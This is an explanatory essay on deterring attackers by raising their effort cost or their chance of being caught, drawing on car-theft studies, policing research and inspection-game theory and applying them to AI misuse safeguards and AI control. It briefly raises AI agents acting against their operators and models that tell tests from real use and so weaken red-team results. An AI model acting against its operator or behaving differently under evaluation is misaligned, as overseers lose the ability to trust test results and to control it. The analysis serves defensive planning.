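# Raising Attackers' Effort or Their Risk of Being Caught in AI Control and Misuse Defence

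## Two ways to stop an attacker, and a simple model of both

Most security defences worsen an attacker's prospects without making the attack impossible. They either make the attack require more time, money or tedious work, or make it more likely that somebody notices the attempt and acts on it. For example, a heavier bicycle chain takes longer to cut, while a camera above the bicycle rack may help bring the thief to court, even though it doesn't slow the cutting.

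Companies that build large AI models have to decide how to mix these kinds of defence. Some users want help with fraud, hacking or weapons. The companies also let models run as agents, programs that carry out long tasks with little supervision, so they have to plan for an agent that works against its operator. Whether it works better to make such behaviour laborious or easy to detect depends a good deal on who the attacker is. Extra effort deters a person, who gives up on a dull task after a few hundred tries, more than a program, which can repeat it all night at almost no cost.

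*Securing AI Through Defense in Depth*, a 2025 briefing by Ben Hayum for the policy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), sorts the burdens on an attacker into difficulty, expense and risk. Hayum's example of expense is unemployment-insurance fraud, where the fraudster has to buy false identities and forge pay stubs, and may spend more than the scheme brings in. His example of risk is burglary, where breaking a window is easy but a burglar who keeps doing it has to contend with alarms and the police. An attacker takes on both difficulty and expense just by trying, so it is simpler to treat them as one quantity.

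### The terms

The *effort cost* is the time, money, skill or computation that one attempt takes, whether or not anyone notices it. For a thief sawing through a bicycle lock, it might be ten minutes of work and some wear on the saw. The *detection probability* is the chance that the defender notices one attempt. For a passenger riding without a ticket, it is the chance that an inspector gets on. The *sanction* is what the attacker loses by being caught, beyond the failed attempt itself. If the inspector puts the passenger off the train and issues a fine, only the fine is a sanction, because losing the ride is part of the failed attempt.

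*Friction* is a defence that makes an attack slow or tedious but still possible. A childproof cap is friction, because a child with a whole afternoon will probably get it off. A *hard barrier* is a defence that patience and ordinary resources cannot overcome. A shopkeeper who empties the till every evening has a hard barrier against theft from it at night, because there is no money in it to steal. *Preparing your security program for AI-accelerated offense* (2026), from the AI company Anthropic, makes the same distinction for computer networks. It counts rate limits, which cap how many requests a user can send in a given time, as friction. Its examples of barriers include login credentials that work only on one physical device and the absence of a network connection.

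A *misuse safeguard* stops people from using an AI system to do harm. The usual safeguards are training the model to refuse harmful requests, screening requests and answers with a separate program, reviewing conversations afterwards, and closing accounts.

In engineering, "control" usually means managing or regulating a running system's behaviour to get a desired outcome (*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, 2026). *AI control* is narrower and covers measures meant to prevent serious harm from an AI system even if that system is trying to cause it. Requiring two signatures on every large payment is a similar measure for a firm's staff, because it works without the firm knowing whether the accountant is honest.

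A *red team* is a group of people or programs that attacks a system to test it, like the stranger a supermarket pays to try walking out with a full bag. Most estimates of how much effort an attack on an AI system takes, and how likely it is to be detected, come from red teams. These estimates are shakier when an AI model plays the attacker, because models can now often tell a test from real use. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* says this makes test results less trustworthy.

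### Work factor and compromise recording

Computer security took the distinction between effort and detection from the makers of safes and locks. In *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), Saltzer and Schroeder set out eight design principles that engineers still quote. They added two more from analysts of physical security, but warned that these apply "only imperfectly to computer systems".

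One of these additions is *work factor*, the principle of comparing the effort needed to get around a mechanism with the resources of the likely attacker. Saltzer and Schroeder gave the example of a four-letter password, which has 26 × 26 × 26 × 26 = 456,976 possibilities. Someone who types one guess every ten seconds at a terminal would need about 53 days of nonstop typing to try them all, so the password might be adequate against that person. A computer that tries a million a second needs less than half a second. The password's strength therefore depends partly on the attacker's tools, and in this example a faster tool reduces it by a factor of ten million.

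Saltzer and Schroeder, though, worried that nobody can calculate the work factor for many mechanisms. Trying every key may be logically hopeless, but an attacker can instead wait for a hardware failure or search for a programming mistake, and it is very hard to estimate reliably how long either will take. The same difficulty applies to a model trained to refuse harmful requests. There is no list of 456,976 wordings to work through, so testers can only set people or programs to the task and see how long they take.

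The other addition is *compromise recording*, the idea that a mechanism that reliably reveals a breach can sometimes replace a more elaborate one that prevents it. Saltzer and Schroeder gave the example of a flimsy file cabinet with an unbreakable padlock. A thief can easily get into the cabinet but has to wreck it, and the next legitimate user sees the damage. A computer can do something similar by recording when each file was last opened, provided that the record is tamperproof and reaches the owner. They thought this worked less well in a computer than in an office, because a break-in usually leaves no physical damage, and a clever intruder can undo the logical damage and edit the log.

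Smith (2012), in *A Contemporary Look at Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 Design Principles*, found that most analysts and developers had come to accept both principles despite the earlier doubts. Work factor drives the demand for longer passwords and encryption keys, and event logs are a standard part of every secure system. Yet Saltzer and Frans Kaashoek left both principles out of the revised list they published in 2009. Measuring work factor also remained a problem. Smith pointed out that guessing an encryption key and scanning a network for a vulnerable server are both trial-and-error searches, but the effort in one can't be directly compared with the effort in the other. A defender therefore can't meaningfully add up "hours to break" across different kinds of weakness.

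### When an attack is worth making

*Deterrence* means preventing an attempt by making it look not worth its costs and risks. The standard account of it comes from the economist Gary Becker. Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, an essay first published in 1968, assumed that a person commits an offence if the expected benefit exceeds what the same time and resources would bring elsewhere. Offenders, on this view, have the same basic motives as everyone else and different costs and benefits. A convenient form of the condition is that an attacker attacks only if

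(1 − p)B − pS − c > 0

where B is the gain from a successful attack, p the detection probability, S the sanction and c the effort cost, all in money or its equivalent.

Becker's essay uses a slightly different formula. A convicted offender keeps the gain and is also punished, so for someone indifferent to risk the condition reduces to B − pS > 0. *Economics of Criminal Behavior* (Eide, 1997) credits Brown and Reynolds (1973) with the version in which only offenders who escape get the gain. The effort cost comes from *Crime, Punishment, and the Market for Offenses* (Ehrlich, 1996), which subtracts the offender's direct costs and the wages they could have earned honestly. Here c stands for both.

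A thief is considering stealing a laptop worth $1,000. The theft would take $100 worth of effort and carry a 10% chance of being caught, in which case the thief would lose the laptop and face a sanction worth $2,000. The expected profit is $900 − $200 − $100 = $600. To bring it down to zero, the owner could raise the thief's effort from $100 to $700, the police could raise the chance of being caught from 10% to 30%, or a court could raise the sanction from $2,000 to $8,000. Each change is up to a different party and has different limits.

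Of the things a defender can increase, the sanction reaches its limit first. Polinsky and Shavell (1998), in *Public Enforcement of Law*, showed why a state might prefer heavy sanctions to frequent ones. A $4,000 fine with a 25% chance of detection and a $10,000 fine with a 10% chance both come to an expected $1,000, but the second needs fewer inspectors. However, a fine can't usefully exceed what the offender owns, and an anonymous user of an AI service may have nothing at stake except the account. The two fines also stop being equivalent if attackers lose the gain when they are caught. With a gain of $2,000 and no effort cost, the attack brings an expected $500 under the frequent fine and $800 under the rare one, because the attacker keeps the gain more often.

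Expected punishment is the chance of punishment multiplied by its size, so it is zero when either factor is zero, as Mendes and McDonald stressed in *Putting Severity of Punishment Back in the Deterrence Package*. Without a sanction, detection still denies the attacker the gain, but the chance of being caught must be much higher to deter them. With S = 0, the laptop thief in the example stays home only once that chance reaches 90%.

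The formula also bears on the old argument over whether making punishment more certain deters better than making it more severe. For the laptop thief, doubling the sanction lowers the expected profit from $600 to $400, while doubling the chance of being caught lowers it to $300. The extra $100 reduction comes from the gain that the thief forfeits when caught. In Becker's model, offenders keep the gain even if they are caught, so he had to conclude from the stronger effect of certainty that offenders enjoy risk. Eide reports that Brown and Reynolds's version does not require that conclusion.

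The p in the formula is the attacker's own estimate, so a camera that nobody knows about deters nobody, though it may still catch a thief. Attackers also differ in how much gain they need before they will break a rule. Ehrlich concluded from this that small changes in cost or risk still affect the total number of offences, even if committed offenders ignore them, because people near their threshold start or stop offending. Effort and detection also partly overlap. Ehrlich's direct costs include whatever the offender spends on escaping punishment, so better detection also raises the effort of an attack for anyone who tries to hide.

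### When the attacker can try again

Becker's condition concerns a single decision. But many attacks on computers are long runs of low-effort attempts, nearly all of which fail, and a small chance per attempt is a poor guide to how the whole run will end.

Suppose that the defender notices each attempt with probability d, and that an unnoticed attempt succeeds with probability q. Suppose also that the first catch ends the attack. Then each attempt has three possible outcomes. The attacker wins with probability q(1 − d), the defender catches the attacker with probability d, and otherwise nothing happens and the attacker tries again from the same position. Since the uneventful rounds change nothing, only the ratio of the decisive outcomes counts, and the chance that the attacker wins before a catch is

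q(1 − d) / (q(1 − d) + d)

Suppose q is 0.1%. If d is zero, an attacker who keeps trying will eventually succeed, after 1,000 attempts on average, at an expected cost of 1,000c. That is $50,000 if each attempt takes $50 of a skilled person's time, but only $50 if a program makes each attempt for five cents, so automation turns what looked like a serious obstacle into a minor expense.

If the defender now notices one attempt in a hundred, the attacker's chance of winning drops from certainty to about 9%. The chance of making a thousand attempts without being caught is about 1 in 23,000. The formula doesn't include c, so the 9% is the same for the $50 attacker and the five-cent attacker, as long as both keep trying.

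| Success chance per unnoticed attempt (q) | Detection chance per attempt (d) | Chance that the attacker wins | Average attempts until the attack ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0 | 100% | 1,000 |
| 0.1% | 1% | 9% | 91 |
| 0.1% | 2% | 4.7% | 48 |
| 0.01% | 1% | 1% | 99 |
| 0.001% | 1% | 0.1% | 100 |
| 10% | 1% | 91% | 9 |

Cutting q from 0.1% to 0.01% lowers the attacker's chance of winning from about 9% to about 1%. A defence that forces the attacker to make more attempts strengthens detection, because each extra attempt is another opportunity to catch them. A filter that stops nine out of ten attacks that used to work does this. A fee per request or a ten-second delay only makes each attempt more expensive or slower, so it doesn't change the attacker's chance of winning.

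The cost of an attempt still affects whether the attacker starts, because in the combined model an attempt is worth making only if q(1 − d)B − dS − c is positive. With q at 0.1%, d at 1% and no sanction, the prize has to exceed about $50,500 when an attempt costs $50, and about $50 when it costs five cents. With a sanction of $10,000, the thresholds are roughly $151,500 and $101,100. Automation that cuts the cost from $50 to five cents therefore removes nearly all of the protection that came from effort, but none of the protection that came from the sanction.

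The last two rows of the table come from a calculation in ARI's briefing. If each of five safeguards blocks 90% of attacks, and they fail independently, an attack gets through all five only 0.001% of the time. With a 1% detection chance, the attacker almost never succeeds. But if a single trick fools all five layers, an attack gets through 10% of the time, and the attacker eventually succeeds in nine cases out of ten. Hayum notes that such layers raise the difficulty and cost of an attack but not the risk of punishment. That is right about punishment, but a layer can also raise d if it reports what it blocks to someone who reads the reports.

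Real attackers' attempts aren't independent. Attackers learn from failures, so q rises, and once they find a method that works they can reuse it. A watchful defender also learns, and may look harder at an account that has already sent fifty strange requests, which raises d. The value of d also depends on how often defenders choose to check, and attackers adjust to that choice. The assumption that getting caught ends the attack is even less reliable. It holds if the attacker is jailed, but not if they can replace a banned account and continue.

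### Detection before and after the harm

The formula also leaves out attempts that succeed but that the defender notices afterwards. Saltzer and Schroeder's padlocked cabinet is an example, since the owner finds the damage after the papers are gone.

Late detection can still be enough if the defender can make what the attacker took worthless. In Saltzer and Schroeder's example, an army that knows the enemy has read its tactical plan may be able to draw up a new one. Similarly, a bank can cancel a stolen card number and issue another. The defender has no comparable remedy once an attacker has read instructions for making a weapon, or once an agent has deleted a database that nobody backed up.

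The attacker's expected profit depends on when detection happens. If detection comes early enough to block the gain, the expected profit is (1 − p)B − pS − c. If it comes later, the attacker keeps B whether or not they are caught, and the expected profit is B − pS − c, which is Becker's original condition with a term for effort added. Late detection raises the laptop thief's expected profit from $600 to $700. If there is also no sanction, the profit is $900 however likely the owner is to find out. A complete log that someone reads the next morning therefore does nothing to deter an anonymous attacker with nothing to lose, although the defender may learn from it which hole to close before the next attempt.

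## Car theft and policing: locks, hidden trackers and the risk of arrest

Two anti-theft devices for cars spread in the late 1980s and the 1990s. The electronic engine immobiliser makes a car hard to start without its key but does nothing to catch the thief. The hidden radio tracker helps the police find a stolen car, sometimes with the thief still inside, without making the car any harder to steal. Economists have measured each device's effect on theft, which allows a fairly direct comparison of effort and detection.

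### Engine immobilisers

An immobiliser blocks a car's electrical circuits when the key is not in the ignition. This prevents hot-wiring, in which a thief starts the engine by connecting the ignition wires directly. The European Union required the device in every new passenger car from October 1998, and many manufacturers began fitting it a few years earlier because they knew the rule was coming.

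Van Ours and Vollaard (2013), in *The Engine Immobilizer*, used this EU rule to estimate the immobiliser's effect on theft in the Netherlands. Simply comparing cars with and without the device would mislead, because protected cars are newer and the risk of theft changes with a car's age. Owners who fear theft may also buy more security, but the rule avoided this problem because it applied to every new car. Van Ours and Vollaard used Dutch theft records from 1995 to 2008 for 24 models, from the Renault Twingo to the Mercedes E-class. The immobiliser became standard in different models in different years, so they could separate its effect from the effects of the car's age, model and year of manufacture, and from the general trend in crime.

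An earlier version of *The engine immobiliser* (2016) reported that the device cut theft of cars fitted with it by 72%, while theft of older cars without it rose by 26%, leaving a net fall of 46%. These figures are differences in natural logarithms, which are close to percentages only when they are small. Converted exactly, the fall for protected cars is about 51%, the rise for older cars about 30% and the net fall about 37%. The published version puts the net fall at 40%.

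The move to older cars is an example of *displacement*, in which attackers switch from a defended target to a weaker one. Dutch thieves could recognise older cars by their licence plate numbering or a discontinued body shape. The estimate of displacement is imprecise, and the data are compatible with almost no displacement or with twice the estimate.

Farrell (2025), in *The great American car crime decline*, argues that the Dutch study understates the immobiliser's effect. About a fifth of new Dutch cars already had one when the data began, and these were probably the models that thieves liked best. The study also measured displacement while there were still many older cars on the road that were easy to steal. Twenty years after the immobiliser appeared, almost 90% of Dutch cars had one, so thieves had few easy targets left to switch to.

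In the United States, Farrell found that theft of cars with immobilisers fell 80% relative to a matched control group, and credits the device with the whole 80% national decline between 1990 and 2020. This is a strong claim, since only about a third of American cars had an immobiliser in 2010, by van Ours and Vollaard's figures. Farrell answers that manufacturers protected the most frequently stolen models first. *What the Kia-Hyundai Crime Wave Tells Us About the Long-Term Decline* (2023), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, adds that Canadian crime fell almost in step with American crime, although the two countries had very different policing and prison policies. This makes it harder to explain the decline by arrests alone.

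The immobiliser did much more against amateurs than against professionals. With the Dutch estimates converted to percentages, theft of small, cheap cars fell by about half, while theft of executive cars fell by about 15%, which is too uncertain to distinguish from zero. Executive cars saw the smaller fall even though new ones had been about four times as likely to be stolen as new city cars. A plausible explanation from police investigators is that joyriders and people who wanted a lift home after a night out gave up when hot-wiring stopped working, while thieves who stole cars to sell found other ways to take them.

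Thieves got around the immobiliser by taking keys from showrooms, from jackets in restaurants and from owners' homes, or by hauling the car away on a flatbed truck. These methods take longer than hot-wiring and give more people a chance to notice, so the immobiliser also indirectly raised the risk of being caught. Thieves took about ten years to learn to reprogram a car's electronics and start it without the original key, which requires preparation and technical knowledge. Van Ours and Vollaard found that the device stayed about equally effective for those ten years. Its effect could have faded sooner, because a compulsory device gives every thief the same obstacle to work on.

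Protection was also cheap. It cost €50 a car, and one theft was averted for every 34 cars fitted, so preventing a theft cost about €1,700. The working paper cites an estimate that the average vehicle theft costs society about €6,600.

Hyundai and Kia sold some models in the United States without immobilisers. Their experience suggests that an easy method of theft can quickly become a problem once it is widely known. According to ConsumerAffairs' *Car thefts down in U.S. as automakers strengthen anti-theft measures*, social media trends such as the "Kia Boys" fuelled a surge in thefts of these cars, and total American vehicle thefts reached a record 1.02 million in 2023. The total fell to 850,708 in 2024, after both companies had improved their cars' protection, and to 659,880 in 2025, according to Used Car News' *Vehicle Thefts Fall in 2025*. Better policing and a weaker market for stolen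 parts probably helped too.

### Hidden trackers

LoJack is a radio transmitter about the size of a deck of cards, hidden in one of many places in a car. When the owner reports a theft, the police switch the transmitter on remotely and follow its signal. *Lojack Benefits All Car Owners in its Area* (1997), a research summary from the US National Bureau of Economic Research, reports that 95% of stolen cars with LoJack were recovered, compared with roughly 60% of stolen cars overall, and that the arrest rate was three times as high for cars with LoJack.

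Ayres and Levitt (1998), in *Measuring Positive Externalities from Unobservable Victim Precaution*, asked whether LoJack trackers also protected cars without them. LoJack needed an agreement with the local police to operate, so it spread city by city, starting in Massachusetts in 1986. The study's data covered 57 American cities with more than 250,000 people from 1981 to 1994, including their economic conditions, police and age structure (University of Notre Dame, *Lojack*, lecture slides). Ayres and Levitt could therefore relate changes in car theft to the tracker's arrival and spread.

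Ayres and Levitt estimated that every three LoJack trackers in central cities prevented one car theft a year. Five years after LoJack entered an area, about 2% of cars had a tracker. At that rate, a central city with 100,000 cars would have 2,000 trackers, which would prevent about 670 thefts a year.

By comparison, it took 34 immobilisers to avert one theft over the whole life of the cars. Part of the gap arises because American cities with LoJack had far more car theft than the Netherlands. But an immobiliser protects only its own car, unless it changes what thieves expect of other cars. A hidden tracker also protects cars without one, because thieves don't know which cars have trackers and so run a slightly higher risk with all of them. Owners who paid for LoJack received less than 10% of the total benefit, so fewer people bought it than would have been best for society.

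The effect is surprisingly large for such a small increase in risk. With 2% of cars fitted, trackers add at most two percentage points to the chance of being caught in any one theft. For the laptop thief in the earlier example, two extra points would lower expected profit only from $600 to $540.

The likely explanation is that professional thieves repeat the crime. The Notre Dame slides give the example of a chop shop, a workshop that dismantles stolen cars for parts. If 3% of cars have a tracker, a shop that takes in 50 stolen cars a year has a 78% chance (1 − 0.97⁵⁰) of receiving at least one with a tracker, and a shop that takes in 100 has a 95% chance. A single tracker can lead the police to the workshop, so the owner risks losing the whole business over one car. LoJack led to the break-up of 53 chop shops in Los Angeles alone. Some of the fall in theft may therefore have come from closing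 workshops and jailing thieves rather than deterring them.

The estimate has other weaknesses. Cities with LoJack averaged 1.8 car thefts per 100 residents, compared with 1.2 in the whole sample, and crime was changing quickly in those years, so LoJack can't be assumed to have caused the 50% decline in car theft that followed its arrival in Boston. But LoJack's arrival brought no appreciable change in other crimes, which counts against a general fall in crime as the explanation.

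### When thieves know which cars have trackers

LoJack's distributor in Mexico gave Ford exclusive use of the tracker for an agreed period. Ford installed it in new cars of certain models in certain states, and its dealers widely advertised which models had it. *Deterrence and Displacement in Auto Theft* (Gonzalez-Navarro, 2008) compared theft by model and state as the programme grew from a trial of one model in one state to 13 models.

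Theft of the equipped models fell by about 55%, but thefts of cars without LoJack rose in neighbouring states, offsetting most of the reduction. The increase was especially large for the same Ford models, which dealers there sold without the tracker. Gonzalez-Navarro found no significant change in thefts in distant states, or among unprotected cars in the states with LoJack.

A simple model of the thief's choice explains the difference from the American result. If 2% of cars have a tracker and thieves can't tell which, they have to assume a 2% chance for every car, so stealing any car becomes a little less attractive. If they know that all the trackers are in one Ford model, they can steal other cars instead at no extra risk, and the trackers protect their owners by shifting theft onto other people.

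The Mexican data also suggest that more trackers don't always deter more theft. The recovery service was free for the first year and then cost about $100 a year, so it covered every new car of a given model but only 40% of three-year-old cars. The reduction in theft stayed roughly constant as coverage fell. Thieves may not have known about the fall, or a 40% chance of a tracker may have been enough to deter them.

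Blocking a crime doesn't always displace it, because switching to another target, method or crime takes time and new knowledge. *Does Regulation of Built-in Security Reduce Crime?* (Vollaard and van Ours, 2011) found that a Dutch building rule requiring burglary-proof doors and windows cut burglary in new homes by 26%. Burglary of older homes didn't rise, and neither did bicycle theft or theft from cars. Farrell reads the wider research as showing that displacement is often partial or absent, and that a local defence sometimes reduces crime nearby as well. Displacement was strongest in Mexico, where thieves could find the same car without a tracker across a state border. The ease of recognising unprotected targets can't fully explain displacement, however, since burglars can usually tell an old house from a new one, yet burglary of older homes didn't rise.

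### The chance of arrest and the length of the sentence

A tracker raises a thief's chance of being caught without changing the sentence for car theft. Research on policing and prisons suggests that raising this chance is more useful than lengthening the sentence. Durlauf and Nagin (2009) reviewed studies in *The Deterrent Effect of Imprisonment* and found that certainty of punishment has a large deterrent effect, but found little evidence that longer sentences have a strong one. In *Deterrence*, Nagin later narrowed the claim to the certainty of being caught. Punishment requires arrest, prosecution, conviction and sentencing, but nearly all the evidence concerns arrest.

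Older statistical studies have similar results but are hard to trust. Entorf (2012), in *Certainty and Severity of Sanctions in Classical and Behavioral Models of Deterrence*, reports a review of 20 of them. In the median estimate, a 10% increase in the probability of punishment went with about 7% less crime, and a 10% increase in severity with about 4% less. However, Durlauf and Nagin point out that errors in counting crimes can by themselves make a higher probability of punishment appear to go with less crime. Suppose a city sends 80 people to prison and records 800 crimes, which gives a measured probability of 10%. If better record-keeping raises the count to 1,000, crime seems to have risen by a quarter and the probability of punishment to have dropped to 8%, though neither has changed.

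Experiments avoid this problem. In Minneapolis, researchers found that 3% of addresses and intersections produced half of all calls to the police. Lawrence Sherman and David Weisburd then randomly assigned some of these crime "hot spots" to receive more patrols, about twice as many on average as the others. Nagin reports that total crime calls fell by 6% to 13%. Seven of nine experiments or near-experiments of this kind found significant reductions in crime, and the studies found no material displacement to the surrounding streets.

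Terror alerts offered another test because they brought more police to the Mall in Washington, D.C., for reasons unrelated to ordinary crime. Police presence there reportedly rose by half during high alerts, and crime fell. In Denmark, robbery and other street crimes rose sharply after German soldiers arrested the entire Danish police force in September 1944. Fraud, which depends less on whether a police officer is in sight, rose less.

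Nagin believes police deter crime mainly as sentinels, whose presence stops a crime from starting, and much less by tracking down offenders afterwards. There is little evidence that faster responses to calls or better investigations materially raise the chance of arrest, partly because most calls come well after the offender has left. A sentinel can also interrupt a crime before the offender gains anything, so patrols do not work only through fear of punishment.

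Longer sentences can deter some crime. Under California's "three strikes" law, a third serious conviction could bring 25 years or more in prison. People with two such convictions had arrest rates about 20% lower than a comparable group with only one. But the imprisonment probably cost far more than the avoided crimes were worth. In Florida, where offenders move from juvenile courts to harsher adult ones at 18, researchers found almost no sudden drop in offending at that age.

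### Attitudes to risk and mistaken beliefs about it

In Becker's model, whether the certainty or the severity of punishment deters more depends on the offender's attitude to risk. A 10% chance of two years in prison and a 20% chance of one year both come to an expected 0.2 years, so someone indifferent to risk would treat them as equal. Severity deters a risk-averse person more, because the second year adds more misery than the first. Someone who enjoys risk would rather gamble on the longer sentence, so, as Becker noted in a later lecture, a higher chance of conviction deters such a person more.

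The greater weight that criminals give to certainty could come from the gain they forfeit when caught, as with the laptop thief, or from the arrest itself, rather than from a liking for risk. Nagin notes that people can lose their job or their standing with friends and family after an arrest, however short the sentence. Suppose that someone with no taste for risk considers this loss as bad as a year in prison, and that the sentence is also one year. With a 10% chance of arrest, the expected loss is equivalent to 0.2 years in prison. Doubling the chance of arrest raises it to 0.4, while doubling the sentence raises it only to 0.3, because the social loss stays the same.

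*Certainty, severity, and their relative deterrent effects* raises the more basic objection that certainty could appear to deter more than severity because of how researchers set up the usual statistical models. The paper derives this from the models' algebra. It also reanalyses data that seemed to favour certainty and finds that they don't support that conclusion. This is a fair criticism of the older studies of crime rates, but it doesn't account for the Minneapolis result, which came from a randomised experiment.

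Offenders also respond to the risk they perceive, and their knowledge is often poor. *Five Things About Deterrence* (2014), from the National Institute of Justice, the US Justice Department's research agency, says that criminals know little about the sanctions for particular crimes, and that the sight of an officer with handcuffs is more likely to influence them than a new law with heavier penalties. Surveys find that people who think punishment is more certain report less offending, or less intention to offend, but the link isn't dependable. In one American survey that Nagin describes, young men who reached the age of adult criminal responsibility raised their estimate of the chance of jail for car theft by 5.2 percentage points, but their reported behaviour showed no convincing change.

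A secret defence deters nobody, so a defender has some reason to advertise it. But thieves who learn exactly where it is can avoid it, as they did in Mexico. LoJack in the United States came close to the best arrangement, because thieves could know that a city had trackers but not which cars had them.

### Effort and risk as separate strategies

Criminologists classify measures like these under *situational crime prevention*, an approach that Ronald Clarke developed, partly with Derek Cornish. It tries to change the setting of a crime instead of the offender's character. In Farrell's summary, a defender can increase the effort or the risks, reduce the rewards or provocations, or remove excuses. An immobiliser increases the effort of stealing a car, while a tracker increases the risk of arrest and also reduces the reward if the police recover the car before the thief can sell it.

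Effort and risk are worth listing separately because they deter different people. The immobiliser stopped many casual thieves, who had little skill and no great need for a particular car, but professionals could go to the trouble of stealing keys or bringing a truck. The tracker was especially dangerous for a professional who handled a hundred cars a year, while a joyrider who took one car would probably never encounter a tracker.

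Locks that make a car harder to steal can also make the thief easier to catch. A thief who needs the owner's key may have to enter a house, where a neighbour or an alarm can reveal the attempt. The benefit is smaller if the thief can do the extra work in private, such as practising reprogramming a car's electronics in a garage.

### Attackers whom no court will reach

Most of this evidence is about thieves whom the local police could arrest. An attacker who works under a false name from a country that won't extradite them has much less to fear from being noticed. In one field trial that Nagin describes, people with unpaid court fines were much more likely to pay when they faced a short but almost certain jail term if they didn't. A letter saying only that the court had noticed the debt would not have threatened them with jail.

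Against an anonymous attacker, the useful part of LoJack is that it recovers the car. By LoJack's own figures, 90% of stolen cars with the device are recovered within 24 hours of the report, often soon enough to deprive the thief of the gain. The arrests and closed chop shops have no equivalent unless somebody can identify the attacker or seize something they value. Patrols also rely on fear of arrest to deter burglars. A warning that a website monitors its users is a weak substitute if the worst outcome is a closed account.

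An immobiliser doesn't depend on a court, so it makes theft as hard for a foreign thief as for a local one. But immobilisers succeeded for so long partly because car theft is physical. Even a thief who knew how to defeat one had to go to each car in person, with the right equipment, and could steal only one at a time. Someone who finds a way past a digital safeguard may be able to repeat it remotely thousands of times.

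Distance also limited displacement in Mexico, where thefts rose in neighbouring states but not detectably in distant ones. It often sets no such limit online, where someone refused by one AI model can send the same request to another a few seconds later.

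## Inspections and airport patrols: what game theory says about checking

Becker's condition treats the chance of getting caught as fixed. But a defender chooses how often to check, and the best choice depends on how often people attack. If nobody steals, searching bags is a waste of time, but stealing becomes easy once the searches stop. Tsebelis (1989), in *The Abuse of Probability in Political Analysis*, compared someone without an umbrella deciding whether to stay at home with a driver deciding whether to speed. The police may react to what people decide, but the rain doesn't. Tsebelis called the mistake of treating the police like the weather the Robinson Crusoe fallacy, presumably because Crusoe, alone on his island, had only nature to deal with.

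Game theory is the mathematics of choices like the driver's, where one person's best move depends on what someone else does. It models checking as an *inspection game*, which researchers have applied to arms control, tax audits, fare evasion and pollution.

### A bag search at the warehouse gate

A worker leaving a warehouse can hide a pair of headphones in a bag, and the guard at the gate can search the bag or wave the worker through. Each decides without knowing what the other will do. As before, B is the worker's gain from a successful theft, S the sanction and c the effort cost. A search costs the firm k, and a missed theft costs it L. For now, a search always finds the headphones and the firm gets them back, so a caught theft costs it only k.

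| | Guard searches | Guard doesn't search |
|---|---|---|
| Worker steals | Worker −S − c, firm −k | Worker B − c, firm −L |
| Worker is honest | Worker 0, firm −k | Worker 0, firm 0 |

If the guard always searched, no worker would steal, so the guard would stop searching. Workers would then start to steal, and the guard would have to search again. Rauhut and Junker (2009), in *Punishment Deters Crime Because Humans Are Bounded in Their Strategic Decision-Making*, compare this with a penalty kick in football, where the goalkeeper wants to dive to the side the kicker picks and the kicker wants the goalkeeper to dive the other way. The only stable outcome, or *equilibrium*, is for both players to choose at random, each with odds that leave the other nothing to gain by changing.

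Suppose the guard searches with probability p. The worker's expected profit from a theft is then (1 − p)B − pS − c, as it was for the laptop thief, and honesty brings 0. The worker is indifferent when the two are equal, which gives

p* = (B − c) / (B + S)

Theft is worthwhile only when the guard searches less often than p*. With headphones worth $100, a sanction of $200 and $10 worth of effort to remove the security tag, p* is 90/300, or 30%. A tag that takes $40 worth of effort to remove would lower it to 20%. If the firm kept the old tag and doubled the sanction to $400, p* would be 18%. The firm can therefore search less often and still deter theft if it makes the tag harder to remove or the sanction heavier.

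| Sanction (S) | p* when effort is $10 | p* when effort is $40 |
|---|---|---|
| $0 | 90% | 60% |
| $200 | 30% | 20% |
| $400 | 18% | 12% |

The better tag cuts the necessary searches by a third whatever the sanction, which saves 30 searches per hundred workers when there is no sanction but only six when the sanction is $400. So raising attackers' effort is most useful to a defender who can't punish anyone, such as a company whose anonymous users lose only an account if caught.

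Real searches miss things, so the worker's chance of getting caught, which is what deters theft, is lower than the chance of being searched. If a search finds only 80% of stolen goods, the guard has to search 37.5% of bags to catch 30% of thefts. If the worker faces no sanction and theft takes $10 of effort, the guard has to catch 90% of thefts, which is impossible even by searching every bag. The better tag lowers that target to 60%, which the guard can reach by searching three bags in four. Similarly, a program that screens requests to an AI model can easily check every one, but if it misses one harmful request in five, it can't deter an attacker who faces no sanction unless the attack also takes considerable effort.

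### Why higher penalties might not reduce attacks

The guard's choice works the same way. Let q be the share of workers who steal. A search costs the firm k for certain, while waving a worker through costs it qL on average. The guard is indifferent when

q* = k / L

If a search costs $2 and a missed theft costs $100, then 2% of workers steal.

Neither the sanction nor the effort cost appears in this formula. Tsebelis concluded that, in equilibrium, changing the sanction affects how often the police enforce the law but not the crime rate. In the warehouse, doubling the sanction to $400 at first deters some workers from stealing. The guards find fewer stolen headphones, so they search less, until 2% of workers are stealing again and the guards are searching 18% of bags instead of 30%.

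The better tag also reduces searches but leaves thefts at 2%, unless removing the tag takes more effort than the headphones are worth, in which case nobody steals them. The firm doesn't save money either, because searches and thefts together still cost it an average of $2 for each worker who leaves. To reduce theft, it has to change the guard's incentives, for example by buying a scanner that halves the cost of a search and so halves the theft rate to 1%.

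Critics didn't accept this as a description of real policing. Tsebelis (1993), in *Penalty and Crime*, replied to alternative models with two new versions of the game, one in which the police and the public each lack information about the other and one with more strategies. In both, penalties again changed police behaviour but not crime. Tullock (1995), in *Further Comments on Penalty and Crime*, objected that the police could frustrate the legislature in this way only if they were unsupervised, and they aren't. This seems partly right. A police chief or a warehouse manager can order a fixed number of searches, which leaves the guard no choice. But the manager also has a budget, and may be as tempted as the guard to cut back when theft is rare.

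### Announcing the rate in advance

A defender who can resist that temptation does much better. *Inspection games* (Avenhaus, von Stengel and Zamir, 2002) describes how an inspector can become the leader in the game by announcing a strategy and committing to it. The idea dates from Maschler's work in the 1960s. Suppose the firm announces that it will search 30% of bags, or slightly more to break the tie, and lets a machine at the gate pick them at random. Workers can no longer hope that the guards will search less, so none has a reason to steal.

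*Recursive Inspection Games* (von Stengel, 2014) proves that the best rate to announce is the same p* as in the game without an announcement. The attacker's reply changes, however, so the firm loses nothing to theft and pays only for searches. This lowers its average cost from $2 a worker to 60 cents. The sanction and the effort cost also become useful again, with the better tag lowering the average cost to 40 cents and the doubled sanction lowering it to 36 cents.

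Such a promise is hard to keep, though, because the searches look unnecessary when they succeed. Once nobody steals, every search finds nothing, and switching the machine off would save money until the workers noticed. Von Stengel's inspector therefore uses something like a roulette wheel, with odds that the other side can verify. Similarly, a company that says it reviews a tenth of its users' conversations can't expect to deter anyone who doubts the claim.

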